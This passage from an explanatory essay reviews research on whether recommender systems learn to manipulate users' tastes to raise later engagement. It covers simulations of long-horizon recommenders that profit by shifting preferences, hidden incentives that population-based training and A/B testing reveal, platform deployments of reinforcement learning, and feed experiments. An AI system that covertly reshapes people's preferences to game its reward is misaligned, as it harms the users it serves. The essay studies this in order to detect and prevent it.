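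The choice of algorithm limits what the experiment shows about industry. Tabular Q-learning provably converges towards the best policy, but its table would be too large for a real catalogue, so a platform would need deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network instead. Kasirzadeh and Evans avoided deep Q-learning because it might have settled on a good policy that did not try to change users. Their result therefore shows what the highest-reward policy looks like under their rules, but it is much weaker evidence of how often large-scale training would reach that policy.

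They expect the same pattern outside politics. For example, if a drinks company's advertisements feature basketball, a recommender could learn to show basketball posts to people with no interest in the sport, because those who become fans respond better to the advertisements. Or if posts about a certain singer get unusually high engagement, the recommender could raise engagement by turning some users into her fans.

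### Predicting how a recommender will change its users

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues used the simulated users described earlier to test whether an operator could detect such a plan before releasing a recommender. Their simulated service contains no text. It represents each user's tastes and each item as directions on a circle. Engagement is highest when the two directions match and negative when they are opposite.

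The users start with tastes around 130°. Users are more predictable, and so easier to engage, when their tastes are around 80° or 270°, especially 270°. Under a random feed, most users drift to the nearer region, at 80°. The long-horizon recommender instead drives them towards 270°, which is 140° from where they began, and concentrates them there.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues trained the myopic recommender (γ = 0) and the long-horizon recommender (γ = 0.99) with the same algorithm. They scored the items users chose in three ways: by the users' tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed under a random feed. The table gives the average total score per session.

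| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Initial tastes | Tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement from 5.71 to 7.49, an increase of 31%. But the same sessions were worth −0.08 when judged by the users' original tastes, so users ended up with a feed they would have had no use for before their tastes changed. An operator who measured only engagement would have concluded that the long-horizon recommender was better.

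The penalized versions rely on what Carroll, Dragan and colleagues call "safe shifts", changes in taste that they are willing to trust. They use two. One is no change at all, and the other is the "natural" drift under a random feed. For each, they measure how far a recommender has moved someone by scoring her chosen items twice:

D = Σ_t E[ r(x_t, u_t) − r(x_t, u_t^safe) ]

Here x_t is the item she chose at time t, u_t is her taste at that time, u_t^safe is the taste she would have had after a safe shift, and r is the resulting engagement. D is large if she likes the items now but would not have liked them after a safe shift. The penalty subtracts both distances from the reward. With the terms rearranged, the recommender maximizes a weighted sum of the three scores in the table, which the experiment weighted equally.

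When judged by users' initial tastes, the penalized long-horizon recommender scored 6.21, compared with 3.61 for the penalized myopic one. Planning ahead is thus not harmful in itself. When drift is penalized, a recommender that counts future penalties does more to avoid it. The penalty reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement to 5.28. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues call this a slight loss, but engagement was 30% lower than without the penalty and 8% lower than the unpenalized myopic recommender's.

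### Doing this without reading anyone's mind

These scores require knowing people's tastes, which no platform can observe, so the method estimates them with the learned user model mentioned earlier:

1. A neural network takes a user's history and estimates her current tastes.
2. A fixed rule turns those tastes into a prediction of what she will choose next, and training adjusts the network until the predictions fit the recorded choices.
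3. To test a new recommender, the software lets it propose a set of items, draws a simulated choice from the model, adds that choice to the history and repeats.
4. The average over many such runs is a forecast of how the new recommender would change its users. The operator can compare this forecast with the safe shifts, or train a penalized recommender on the simulated users before any real person sees it.

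A variant estimates what someone's tastes were before the earlier recommendations, because the tastes of people in a platform's logs may already have changed.

In the simulation, the network estimated tastes almost as well as a calculation that used the true rules. It correctly ranked the penalized long-horizon recommender above the unpenalized one, but it overestimated the value of the unpenalized one's sessions. Judged by users' initial tastes, it valued them at 1.28, when the true figure was −0.08. Someone relying on this forecast would have chosen the better recommender but wrongly believed that the unpenalized one did users some good.

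The method might be less accurate on a real platform. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues had to assume they knew the rule connecting tastes to choices, although a moderately wrong rule did not hurt the estimates much. They also took half of their training sessions from a feed that was random most of the time, which made it easier to predict how people change under a random feed, but a company's logs come mostly from recommenders that show people what they are likely to click on.

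A shift may also be good even if the penalty does not treat it as "safe". Someone who discovers a love of opera through a feed has moved away from her initial tastes, and the penalty would count this against the recommender. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and will penalize some harmless recommenders, and they do not want systems that try to freeze people's preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a more permissive version, which limits how far a system may move someone from a baseline, both at each step and in total, and lets the baseline depend on culture and stage of development.

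### Were the users built to be changed?

The main objection to both simulations is that the researchers built in users whom a recommender can profitably change. In the first, every opposing post makes a partisan more valuable, and in the second, users become more valuable as they approach 270°. Given these rules, it is unsurprising that an algorithm designed to maximize long-term reward uses them.

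The researchers largely concede this. Kasirzadeh and Evans do not claim to simulate polarization accurately. They say they wanted an environment where tampering was possible, to see whether the agent would learn it. Besides warning that real settings may not reward changing users in this way, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues point out that real people's preferences also depend on beliefs about the world, which their simulated users lack. They add that a model of real users might need far more data.

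Both simulations also omit the risk that users leave, which would make manipulation less rewarding. The partisan receives all thirty posts, however annoyed she becomes, and the users on the circle must pick something from every set of items, an assumption that Carroll, Dragan and colleagues call unrealistic. In the illustrative calculation, if the user had a 10% chance of closing the app for good after each opposing post, she would have a 53% chance of still being there after six of them. The plan's expected total would fall from 17.6 clicks to about 9.5, and the recommender would get more clicks by showing her thirty aligned posts.

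The effect also has to last. If an opposing post raised her interest in aligned posts only for the next five posts, the recommender would gain 0.2 clicks, less than the 0.3 it loses by showing the opposing post. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the effect never fades.

Users might defend themselves without leaving the platform. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who know that content influences them and respond by consuming less of it. Such users can prevent or limit unwanted shifts in their opinions while still benefiting from the platform. This is also a model, so it has the same weakness as the simulations, but it shows how much the outcome depends on assumptions about people.

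Still, the objection is stronger against the particular plan of annoying partisans than against the general idea that changing users can be profitable. A recommender could make its users more profitable by gentler means, such as the video in the first section that builds a taste for later visits. This only requires some tastes to be easier to serve than others, perhaps because there is more content for them or because strong interests produce more clicks than mild ones. Both seem likely on a large platform. But we cannot tell from a simulation whether feeds can change real people's tastes enough, and for long enough, for the later gains to outweigh what the recommender gives up at first.

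The simulations do help explain why a recommender would have an incentive to change users. Neither recommender could read or write, and the second had no text to process. The incentive came from the reward and the planning horizon, and it disappeared for the centrist user, whose later clicks did not depend on what he had seen.

### Where platforms use reinforcement learning

Most recommenders have probably been closer to the myopic kind. *RecoMind* (2025) describes traditional systems as typically greedy one-step models and calls moving an industrial system to reinforcement learning costly and risky. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) reports that ranking by predicted brief engagement is common in the industry. The weights that X published in August 2026 fit this description. But several large platforms have used less myopic systems.

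Facebook open-sourced Horizon, a platform for applied reinforcement learning, in 2018. The company at least experimented with using it to adjust notifications, with a deep Q-network making the decisions. Notifications depend less on language than a news feed does, since they can influence people mainly through when they arrive. A deep Q-network is designed to count future rewards, which suggests some planning, but it is unclear whether a myopic method, which counts only immediate rewards, would have done just as well.

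According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a YouTube recommender that Chen and colleagues described in 2019 learned a policy for choosing among roughly a million videos based on a user's watch history. YouTube judged it by the time people spent watching. However, the policy only nominated videos, as did other systems, and a separate model scored the combined list and built the page. A plan that depended on showing someone several unwelcome videos in a row would have worked only if that model also put those videos on the page.

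The YouTube policy also had limited opportunities to discover such a plan. It could observe a video's reward only when a real user saw the video, so it could not generate new experience and learned from logs that other systems had helped to produce. Logs from recommenders that try to please people may contain few examples of someone who received six unwelcome videos and then became more engaged. Kasirzadeh and Evans's agent learned from simulated users, so it could generate as much experience as it needed.

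The clearest example of a long horizon comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent trained to maximize the value of the relationship between a viewer and an author over all their later encounters, which may be far apart. The agent sets a weight that raises or lowers an author's ranking score for a particular viewer, rather than choosing videos directly. It is rewarded when the viewer clicks, watches for long enough, follows the author or sends a gift.

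These events form a progression from click to follow to gift. About 3% of the training examples include a click, 0.2% a follow and only 0.01% a gift, so the system uses the frequent early signals to help it learn about the rare later ones. Kuaishou could match an interaction with an earlier one between the same viewer and author only 47% of the time, so the engineers trained a second model to predict what state the relationship would be in when the two next met. Li, Gao and colleagues report that the system improved both user satisfaction and the platform's profits in live tests.

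This comes close to the example of turning users into a singer's fans. The objective rewards moving a viewer from clicking to following to giving, so changing what the viewer does later is the system's purpose. That gives the system an incentive to influence people, which is the first part of the definition of manipulation. The second part remains unsettled, because the agent may simply be introducing viewers to authors they are glad to have found. However, the agent earns the same reward for a gift whether the sender is a delighted fan or regrets it the next morning.

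Kuaishou has also put reinforcement learning into its main feeds, which have 400 million daily users. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a week-long test, on 5% of traffic, of a single generative model tuned towards users' preferences with reinforcement learning. The model performed as well as the company's existing multi-stage recommender. When a reward model also selected among its recommendations, time spent rose by 0.54% in the main app and 1.24% in the Lite version.

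Kuaishou treats a 0.1% change in time spent as statistically significant. A company that looks for gains that small would need a strong reason to accept a loss of 8% from the preference penalty, let alone 30%.

The company deployed a successor, described in *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), in the same feeds. Likes, follows, comments and forwards rose by between 9.6% and 29.2%. Views of new videos with little history fell by 44.7% in the main app and 36.7% in Lite. This drop is concerning even if the system does no planning, because a steady supply of new items keeps interests from becoming extreme in models of myopic feeds.

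A recommender that uses reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily plan across visits, since the method can also train a model on immediate rewards alone. A recommender can also take future behaviour into account without being a full reinforcement-learning agent. *Impatient Bandits* describes one that adds two predictions for each item, the chance of a brief response now and the strength of the listening habit that might follow. The paper arrives at this score by simplifying a general reinforcement-learning model. The recommender favours items that form habits, although it never plans a sequence of recommendations. To judge whether a system has an incentive to change its users, we need to know which future events count towards its score, and we can't learn that from the name of the algorithm.

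### Has a deployed recommender learned such a plan?

It is still unknown whether any of these systems has learned to change people's tastes to increase later engagement. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. The Kuaishou results do not answer the question, because a rise in engagement does not show how the recommender achieved it.

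Even modest average gains could come from large changes in a few people. If a recommender changed 2% of its users so that they spent 50% more time in the app, and had no effect on anyone else, average time spent would rise by 1%. A small improvement for everyone could produce the same average.

Logs might contain a more specific sign: a run of posts that the user was unlikely to click on, followed by a switch to posts that she now clicks on more than before. But recommenders also show people items they are unlikely to click on to learn their tastes, as the simulated agent did in its profiling phase. The pattern is suspicious if such posts continue after the system has enough data to predict what she likes. Even that could have an innocent explanation, such as a rule that requires variety.

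A platform could get stronger evidence by randomly assigning users to two versions of a recommender that differ only in γ, then measuring both groups' interests away from the feed. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues compared such versions using simulated people. If the long-horizon group's interests moved further, and towards the content that is easiest for the platform to serve, the longer horizon would be the likely cause.

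## How choosing between trained models can reward changing the user

Companies compare versions of their recommenders on real users and keep the ones that score best. This selection adds a second layer of optimization after training, and it can reward changing users even if every version is myopic.

In an invented example, a company chooses between two rankers, P and Q, both trained only to predict the next click. P gets 5 clicks per user per day and leaves its users as they were. Q, through some accident of training, favours posts that are slightly less clickable but habit-forming. It gets 4.9 clicks per user on the first day, and its users click 1% more each day after that. Over three days P is ahead, by 15 clicks per user to 14.8. Over thirty days Q is ahead, by about 170 to 150, so the company keeps Q if it runs the longer test. That choice rewards Q for forming a habit in its users,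 which its training never did.

### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this effect in small simulations in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They note that a recommender can become more accurate either by learning to predict its users better or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. Changing them is an example of auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a learning system's inputs that its own outputs cause. When a crash predictor trained on summer data is used on snowy roads, the shift in its inputs is not auto-induced, because the predictor did not cause the snow. Auto-induced shift can be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes the crashes it predicts less common.

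A recommender can cause two kinds of shift:

- Covariate shift changes who the users are. An outlet that publishes inflammatory articles may attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones. Its predictions can then improve although no reader has changed her mind.
- Concept shift changes what given users like. A reader who sees one kind of article becomes more interested in that kind.

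Only concept shift involves a preference shift, but either kind can raise a recommender's accuracy.

Krueger and colleagues also distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued, which people often confuse. An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve the score. It is revealed to a learner that would acquire the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and experience, and otherwise it is hidden. It is pursued if the learner behaves that way. For example, if some users are harder to predict than others, an incentive to drive them away is present. Myopic training can hide this incentive, but an outer process that compares recommenders after many rounds may reveal it. Even then, a recommender may not pursue it, because learning which posts drive people away could be too difficult.

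Krueger and colleagues often prefer to hide an incentive from a system rather than reward the system for keeping people's preferences the same, because they do not want to stop good arguments or evidence from changing people's minds.

### Training a population

The outer process in most of their experiments is population-based training, which Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in 2017. It trains many learners side by side:

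1. Each learner trains by its ordinary method for T steps. T is called the interval.
2. The software measures how well each learner performs.
3. It replaces the worst 20% of learners with copies of learners from the best 20%. The copies include both the parameters, which are the numbers that training has adjusted, and the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the speed of learning.
4. It makes small random changes to everyone's hyperparameters, and the cycle starts again.

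Most methods of this type adjust only the settings. Population-based training also copies parameters, so a behaviour that one learner acquired by chance can spread to the others.

### Two tests with a hidden way to score better

Krueger and colleagues built two very simple environments, which they call unit tests. In each, a learner can improve its score in the intended way or by changing its own future inputs, and it fails if it does the latter.

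In the first test, the learner predicts two numbers at every step, and its loss is the sum of the two squared errors. Both numbers vary randomly around 0, so the intended prediction is 0 for both. But if one prediction is above 0.5, the other number will be exactly 0 at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, always predicting 0 for both gives an average loss of 2 per step. Keeping one prediction just above 0.5 and the other at 0 lowers the average to about 1.25. Ordinary training doesn't find this solution, because it reduces only the current loss and the benefit comes one step later.

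The second test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting although both would do better if both cooperated. An agent plays against its own previous move and receives these rewards:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting adds 0.5 to the agent's reward in the current round and subtracts 1 in the next. Constant defection therefore yields −0.5 per round, compared with 0 for constant cooperation. The agent's discount factor is 0, so it should defect. Cooperation counts as failure in this test because it means the agent gives up reward now to improve the situation it will face later, much as a recommender might with a user.

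The basic learners almost never failed either test without an outer loop, but they often failed with population-based training if the population was large and the interval short. Populations in the second test ranged from 10 to 1,000. A larger population is more likely to contain a learner that happens to sacrifice present reward, and a shorter interval gives the software more opportunities to copy that learner.

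Agents cooperated even when T was 1, meaning each selection depended on the reward from a single round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection favored cooperators because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, and so receives the better reward. In their example, one of five cooperating agents starts to defect. It earns 0.5, and the software copies it over another agent. In the next round, the copy earns 0.5 because the agent it replaced had cooperated, but the original defector earns −0.5. If we apply the rules for one more round, both defectors earn −0.5 while the three cooperators earn 0, and selection starts to remove the defectors.

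Two control experiments support this account. When the researchers used a different outer algorithm, which maximized total reward over the last T rounds, agents cooperated only if T was above 1. In 10 of 30 runs, Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 and no outer loop mostly cooperated. Q-learning estimates the value of each move by averaging past rewards, so cooperating looks better if the agent's past cooperative moves mostly came right after other cooperative moves. However, this result required an artificial start, with one invented memory of defecting and a first state fixed at "cooperate". Without that start, Q-learning always learned to defect.

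### Moving the learners around

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which runs N learners in N copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. If N is larger than the number of steps between selections, no learner returns to the same copy before the next selection. An agent that cooperates still gives up reward, but the benefit goes to the next agent to enter that copy. Selection no longer favours cooperation, because it raises a competitor's score.

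In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level seen without an outer loop. It worked less well with 10 learners and an interval of 1, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

### A simulated news service

The third experiment is closer to a feed, with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, and more loyal types arrive more often. A small neural network predicts which article she will choose and puts one at the top. Her type's loyalty then rises or falls in proportion to its interest in the top article, at a rate of 0.03. Its interest in that kind of article also rises by 0.003, and the software rescales all the type's interests, so the others shrink slightly.

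Each of 20 recommenders had its own copy of the user population. Every ten steps, the software replaced the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate ones. The researchers ran 20 trials with this selection and 20 matching trials without it. The software didn't adjust the recommenders' settings, so any difference between the two sets of trials came from the copying alone.

All the recommenders shifted their users, because the simulation's rules made that unavoidable. With selection, accuracy rose sooner, the user base and users' interests both changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The user base typically shrank to a single type within a few hundred steps.

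Accurate recommenders might cause more shift whether or not anyone selects them, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders with the same accuracy. Recommenders under selection caused less shift than the others when accuracy was below about 60%, and more when it was above. The researchers conclude that only fairly strong predictors could exploit the incentive. This evidence is weaker than that from the unit tests. Shift accumulates over a run and the comparison pools all time steps, so some of the difference could come from when each recommender reached a given accuracy. The pattern also depended on user types being about equally common at the start and on the user base changing faster than users' interests.

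In this simulation, context swapping did not significantly affect the shift under selection, and without selection it mainly slowed the recommenders' learning. Krueger and colleagues believe that it doesn't suit this environment. The copies begin with identical users but drift apart, so a recommender's predictions may be wrong for the users in the copy it moves to. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the same move is best in every copy.

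### How closely product testing resembles the outer loop

Krueger and colleagues did not study product tests, so applying these results to companies is an inference by analogy. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares the results. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating for the Long Term* that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year. They drew on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities.

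Some of these tests measure whether people come back. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a two-month test at Pinterest with around 12 million users in each group. Clicks on items that people returned to were between 0.95% and 1.42% higher with the new version, and the gain was larger over seven days than within one day. Users may have formed a habit, or the new version may have shown them things worth returning to.

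A user normally stays with the same version throughout a test, so if a version makes her more active in the first week, her activity in the fourth week also counts toward that version's results. In this important respect, the version is like a learner that never leaves its environment.

Selection can also accumulate effects that are too small for any one test to detect. Ting and Hung (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Long-Term Experimentation*, treat a series of launches as noisy steps towards whatever the test metric rewards. Suppose one kind of change improves the metric by a fifth of the test's standard error, and its opposite worsens it by the same amount. With a 5% significance threshold, a company launches the first kind in 7.5% of tests and the second in 3.3%. After 500 tests of each, it has launched about 37 changes that improve the metric and 16 that worsen it.

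If the metric is a biased measure of the real goal, the product settles around the wrong point, and the loss grows with the square of the bias. By analogy, a company that wants satisfied users but chooses between versions by how often users return could gradually end up with a product that changes people, without any single test showing that it does.

Product testing differs from the simulations in ways that mostly weaken the effect. Engineers design the candidates, and they usually compare settings and model designs instead of copying learned parameters through a population. *Experimenting, Fast and Slow* (Feng, Daulton and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta uses tests to tune ranking policies by Bayesian optimization. Krueger and colleagues say this method gives an outer loop less control than population-based training does. Product tests also reward driving people away less than the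 simulations did. The simulations judged recommenders only on users who turned up, whereas *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) requires an outcome for everyone assigned to a test, with zeros for those who bought nothing. If a company follows that rule, a user who leaves lowers the score.

Most tests also last two weeks or less, according to evidence from 13 organizations cited by Sigerson and colleagues. Workshop participants reported that a ranking change on social media takes around a month to reach half of its long-run effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a one-week test captures about 15% of it and a two-week test about 28%.

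However, longer tests would seldom pick a different winner. Across 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. Rankers like Q, which lose early and win late, therefore seem uncommon, at least over two months.

When a longer test reverses the result of a shorter one, it often favours the version that users would probably prefer, so choosing models by long-run behaviour can reward quality as well as compulsive use. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking formula, the most important of which counted against clickbait and pages built to carry advertisements. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks,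 but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group.

### Measuring what a product has taught its users

Google has measured this kind of change directly in advertising. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied "ads blindness" and "ads sightedness", which are changes in how likely people are to interact with the ads on a search page. To separate what users had learned from their immediate reaction to a new version, they followed each A/B test, which usually lasted about three months, with a "post-period" in which both groups received the same version. Any remaining difference between the groups must come from what they saw during the test.

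A post-period gives no results until the test is over, so the researchers added a group that received the new version but consisted of different users every day. These users came from a large pool that otherwise saw the old version, so they had almost no experience of the new one. Comparing them with the users who stayed on the new version throughout showed how people changed during the test. In ten such comparisons, people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level that depended on the quality of the advertisements they had seen.

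Google then built these learned effects into its criterion for judging changes. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, and again only by analogy, this reveals an incentive to change users, because a version scores higher if it makes people more willing to click on advertisements. Google reduced the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues describe as good for both users and the business. But a version that increased clicking in a way people regretted would score just as well.

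The group with new users every day resembles context swapping, although Google used it only for measurement. If a company chose its rankers by their results with such users, no ranker would benefit from changing anyone. This method might also avoid the problem that made context swapping fail in the simulation, because everyone in the pool has used the same earlier version. But a ranker also wouldn't benefit from earning people's trust, so Facebook might well have kept its clickbait under this method.

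### When software runs the tests

YouTube has automated much of the outer loop. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents built on Google's Gemini language models that propose changes to a video ranker, train the new versions, choose which ones to test on live traffic and end unpromising tests. Training fits each ranker to a substitute reward, and the outer loop searches for the configuration whose ranker does best on YouTube's business metrics. The agents can also rewrite the reward. One rewritten reward raised the main metric for the part of the site where it was used by 0.17% and the YouTube-wide metric by 0.05%. The system runs on the order of 100 experiments a week, while human engineers run 1 to 10.

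YouTube's ranker already estimates long-term value, so this is not a case of selection acting on a myopic learner. But in the unit tests, larger populations and more frequent selection made failures more common. If the same is true at YouTube, running at least ten times as many experiments makes it more likely that some version wins by changing its users.

In YouTube's system, engineers still supply the initial research idea and review the metrics at the end. *AgentX* (2026) describes a similar system in which a new version must pass automatic safety limits and human review before it receives a live score. A post-period, in which both groups get the same feed, would help reviewers see whether a version had changed its users. If it had not, its advantage should largely disappear during that period.

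A myopic ranker has no incentive to change its users' tastes, but the ranker and the process that selects it can have one together. Inspecting the ranker's objective would not reveal this incentive.

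## What experiments on real social media feeds have measured

Simulations and companies' own tests do not establish how feeds affect what real people feel and think, so researchers have altered volunteers' feeds and then surveyed them. The results can look contradictory, partly because public debate often treats four outcomes as one: time and clicks, mood, feelings about political opponents, and opinions or other lasting preferences. A feed can change one of these without changing the others.

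### How researchers altered the feeds

Two experiments compared a platform's ranked feed with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a person follows. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one during the 2020 US election. They worked with Meta, which owns both services.

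Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on X without the company's help, reported in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*. X let its users choose between a ranked tab and a chronological one, so the researchers could pay 4,965 active users in the United States to stay on a randomly chosen tab for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Because 76% of the participants had used the ranked tab before the experiment and 24% the chronological one, the researchers could test the effect of switching the ranking on as well as off.

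Other experiments changed the mix of content. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), another study from the collaboration with Meta, researchers reduced by about a third the content that 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources during the 2020 campaign.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. After three days without changes, the extension intervened for seven. A large language model checked each political post for eight features, such as partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship, and counted a post as hostile if it had at least four. For some participants, the extension pushed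 hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. For others, it inserted hostile posts that matched their own politics, which raised exposure by 23%. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds the extension left unchanged.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site that resembles YouTube instead of using a live feed. They filled it with real YouTube videos and recommendations, but didn't personalize the recommendations to anyone's viewing history. They ran four experiments between 2021 and 2024, with 8,883 people in total. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose the next from four recommendations, up to five videos in all. A "balanced" system offered two videos on each side of the issue, while a "slanted"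 one offered three that agreed with the video just watched and one that didn't.

### Time and clicks

Ranked feeds hold people's attention better than chronological ones, as their operators intend. Guess and colleagues found that people whose feeds were switched from ranked to chronological spent substantially less time on Facebook and Instagram and were less active there.

Gauthier and colleagues combined several measures of people's use of X into an index. Switching the ranking on raised the index by 0.14 standard deviations, and effects from 0.03 to 0.25 were reasonably compatible with the data (the 95% confidence interval). In a bell-shaped distribution, that increase would move the average user to about the 56th percentile. Switching the ranking off lowered the index by 0.06, but the interval ran from −0.12 to 0.01, so the true effect could be zero. Posts in the ranked feed averaged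 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed.

It is less clear whether hostile posts in particular increase use. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in visits, reposts, likes or time spent when they added or removed such posts, and they suggest that a platform could reduce hostility without much harm to its business. Their data are too imprecise to settle this. Participants who saw more hostile posts reposted 1.07% of what they saw, compared with 0.52% in their control group. Those who saw fewer reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74% in theirs. Both differences suggest that hostile posts attract reposts, though either could be due to chance. A company like Kuaishou, which can detect a 0.1% change in time spent, might find a drop in use that a study of 1,256 people would miss.

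In Liu and colleagues' experiments, where viewing time averaged 23 minutes, one-sided recommendations had large effects on how long people watched, increasing it in some cases and reducing it in others. In one experiment on the minimum wage, political moderates who started with a liberal video stayed 7.3 minutes longer if the recommendations were slanted. In the experiment on gun control, slanted recommendations led moderates who started with a conservative video to leave 4.9 minutes earlier. The researchers suggest that the "moderates" in their sample leaned somewhat to the left, so a run of conservative videos may have put them off. If so, unwelcome content can drive people away, a risk that the simulations of user tampering left out.

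### Mood

Feeds affect how people feel while they are reading, but researchers have not found that the effect lasts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, audited how Twitter (now X) ranked tweets in February 2023. They collected the top ten tweets in each participant's ranked feed and the ten newest from accounts that the participant followed. The 806 participants then rated these tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

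The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and made readers angrier, by 0.27. Among political tweets, the differences were 0.75 and 0.37. Readers also reported slightly more sadness (0.09), anxiety (0.12) and happiness (0.12). Milli and colleagues had expected happiness to rise and anger, sadness and anxiety to fall, because platforms test whether their rankings bring users back. All four rose, so this testing evidently did not remove posts that upset people.

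Piccardi and colleagues measured mood by inserting short surveys into people's feeds. On a scale from 0 to 100, anger fell by 5.05 points (interval 2.42 to 7.68) when the extension demoted hostile posts and rose by 5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) when it added them. Sadness moved the same way, by about 4 points. But they found no significant effect in the survey after the experiment, which asked how often people had felt various emotions on social media during the past week. Gauthier and colleagues also found no significant effect on life satisfaction after seven weeks. Either the changes in mood fade quickly, or people don't remember their moods precisely enough for later surveys to detect the changes.

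### Feelings about political opponents

Affective polarization is dislike of people who support the other party. Researchers often measure it by asking people to rate opponents on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did (interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be tiny or about twice as large as estimated. The later *Science* version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, also reports a shift of about two points.

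The researchers compare the two one-week shifts with 3 and 3.6 years of growing partisan animosity in the United States. This implies a national trend of only about 0.7 degrees a year, so the shifts are smaller than the comparison may suggest. The researchers measured the effect the day after the experiment ended, so we don't know whether it lasted.

This experiment is among the clearest evidence that selection alone can change how people feel about others. The software used a language model to recognize hostile posts written by people and then moved them, but it wrote nothing itself. About 74% of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so the influence was covert for most of them.

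Milli and colleagues' audit found an effect in the same direction. After reading a political tweet from the ranked feed, people felt worse about their opponents (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own side (0.08) than after reading one from the chronological feed. But these were immediate reactions to single tweets and may not add up to a lasting change in attitude.

The other experiments found little or no effect. Neither the chronological feed tested by Guess and colleagues nor the reduction of like-minded content on Facebook had a significant effect on affective polarization. On X, Gauthier and colleagues found that turning on the ranking changed their combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization by only −0.004 standard deviations. Liu and colleagues found no consistent effect of slanted recommendations.

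Replacing a whole ranking changes many things at once, so these null results are compatible with the effect of hostile posts. In Guess and colleagues' experiment, the chronological feed contained more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, it also contained less uncivil content. If some of these changes made people warmer towards their opponents and others colder, the effects could have cancelled out.

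The experiments also differed in how much political content they affected. Political information and news made up only a small fraction of what Facebook users saw from like-minded sources in 2020. Piccardi and colleagues accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political. About a third of the posts these participants saw were political, and the researchers removed nearly all of the hostile ones.

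### Opinions and lasting preferences

The strongest evidence that a deployed feed changes political opinions comes from the 1,206 people in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment who had been using the chronological tab. After about seven weeks, those whom the researchers had moved to the ranked tab differed from those who had stayed:

- Their policy priorities matched those of Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime, 4.7 percentage points more often (interval 0.7 to 8.7).
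- They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (0.8 to 10.2).
- They were 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky (1.8 to 13.0).

Testing many opinions separately makes it likely that some will appear to change by chance, so the researchers combined all the questions about policy and current news into one index. The index moved in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (0.04 to 0.21), enough to take an average person to about the 55th percentile. The change seems to have occurred among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely moved. However, the sample was too small to test this difference reliably.

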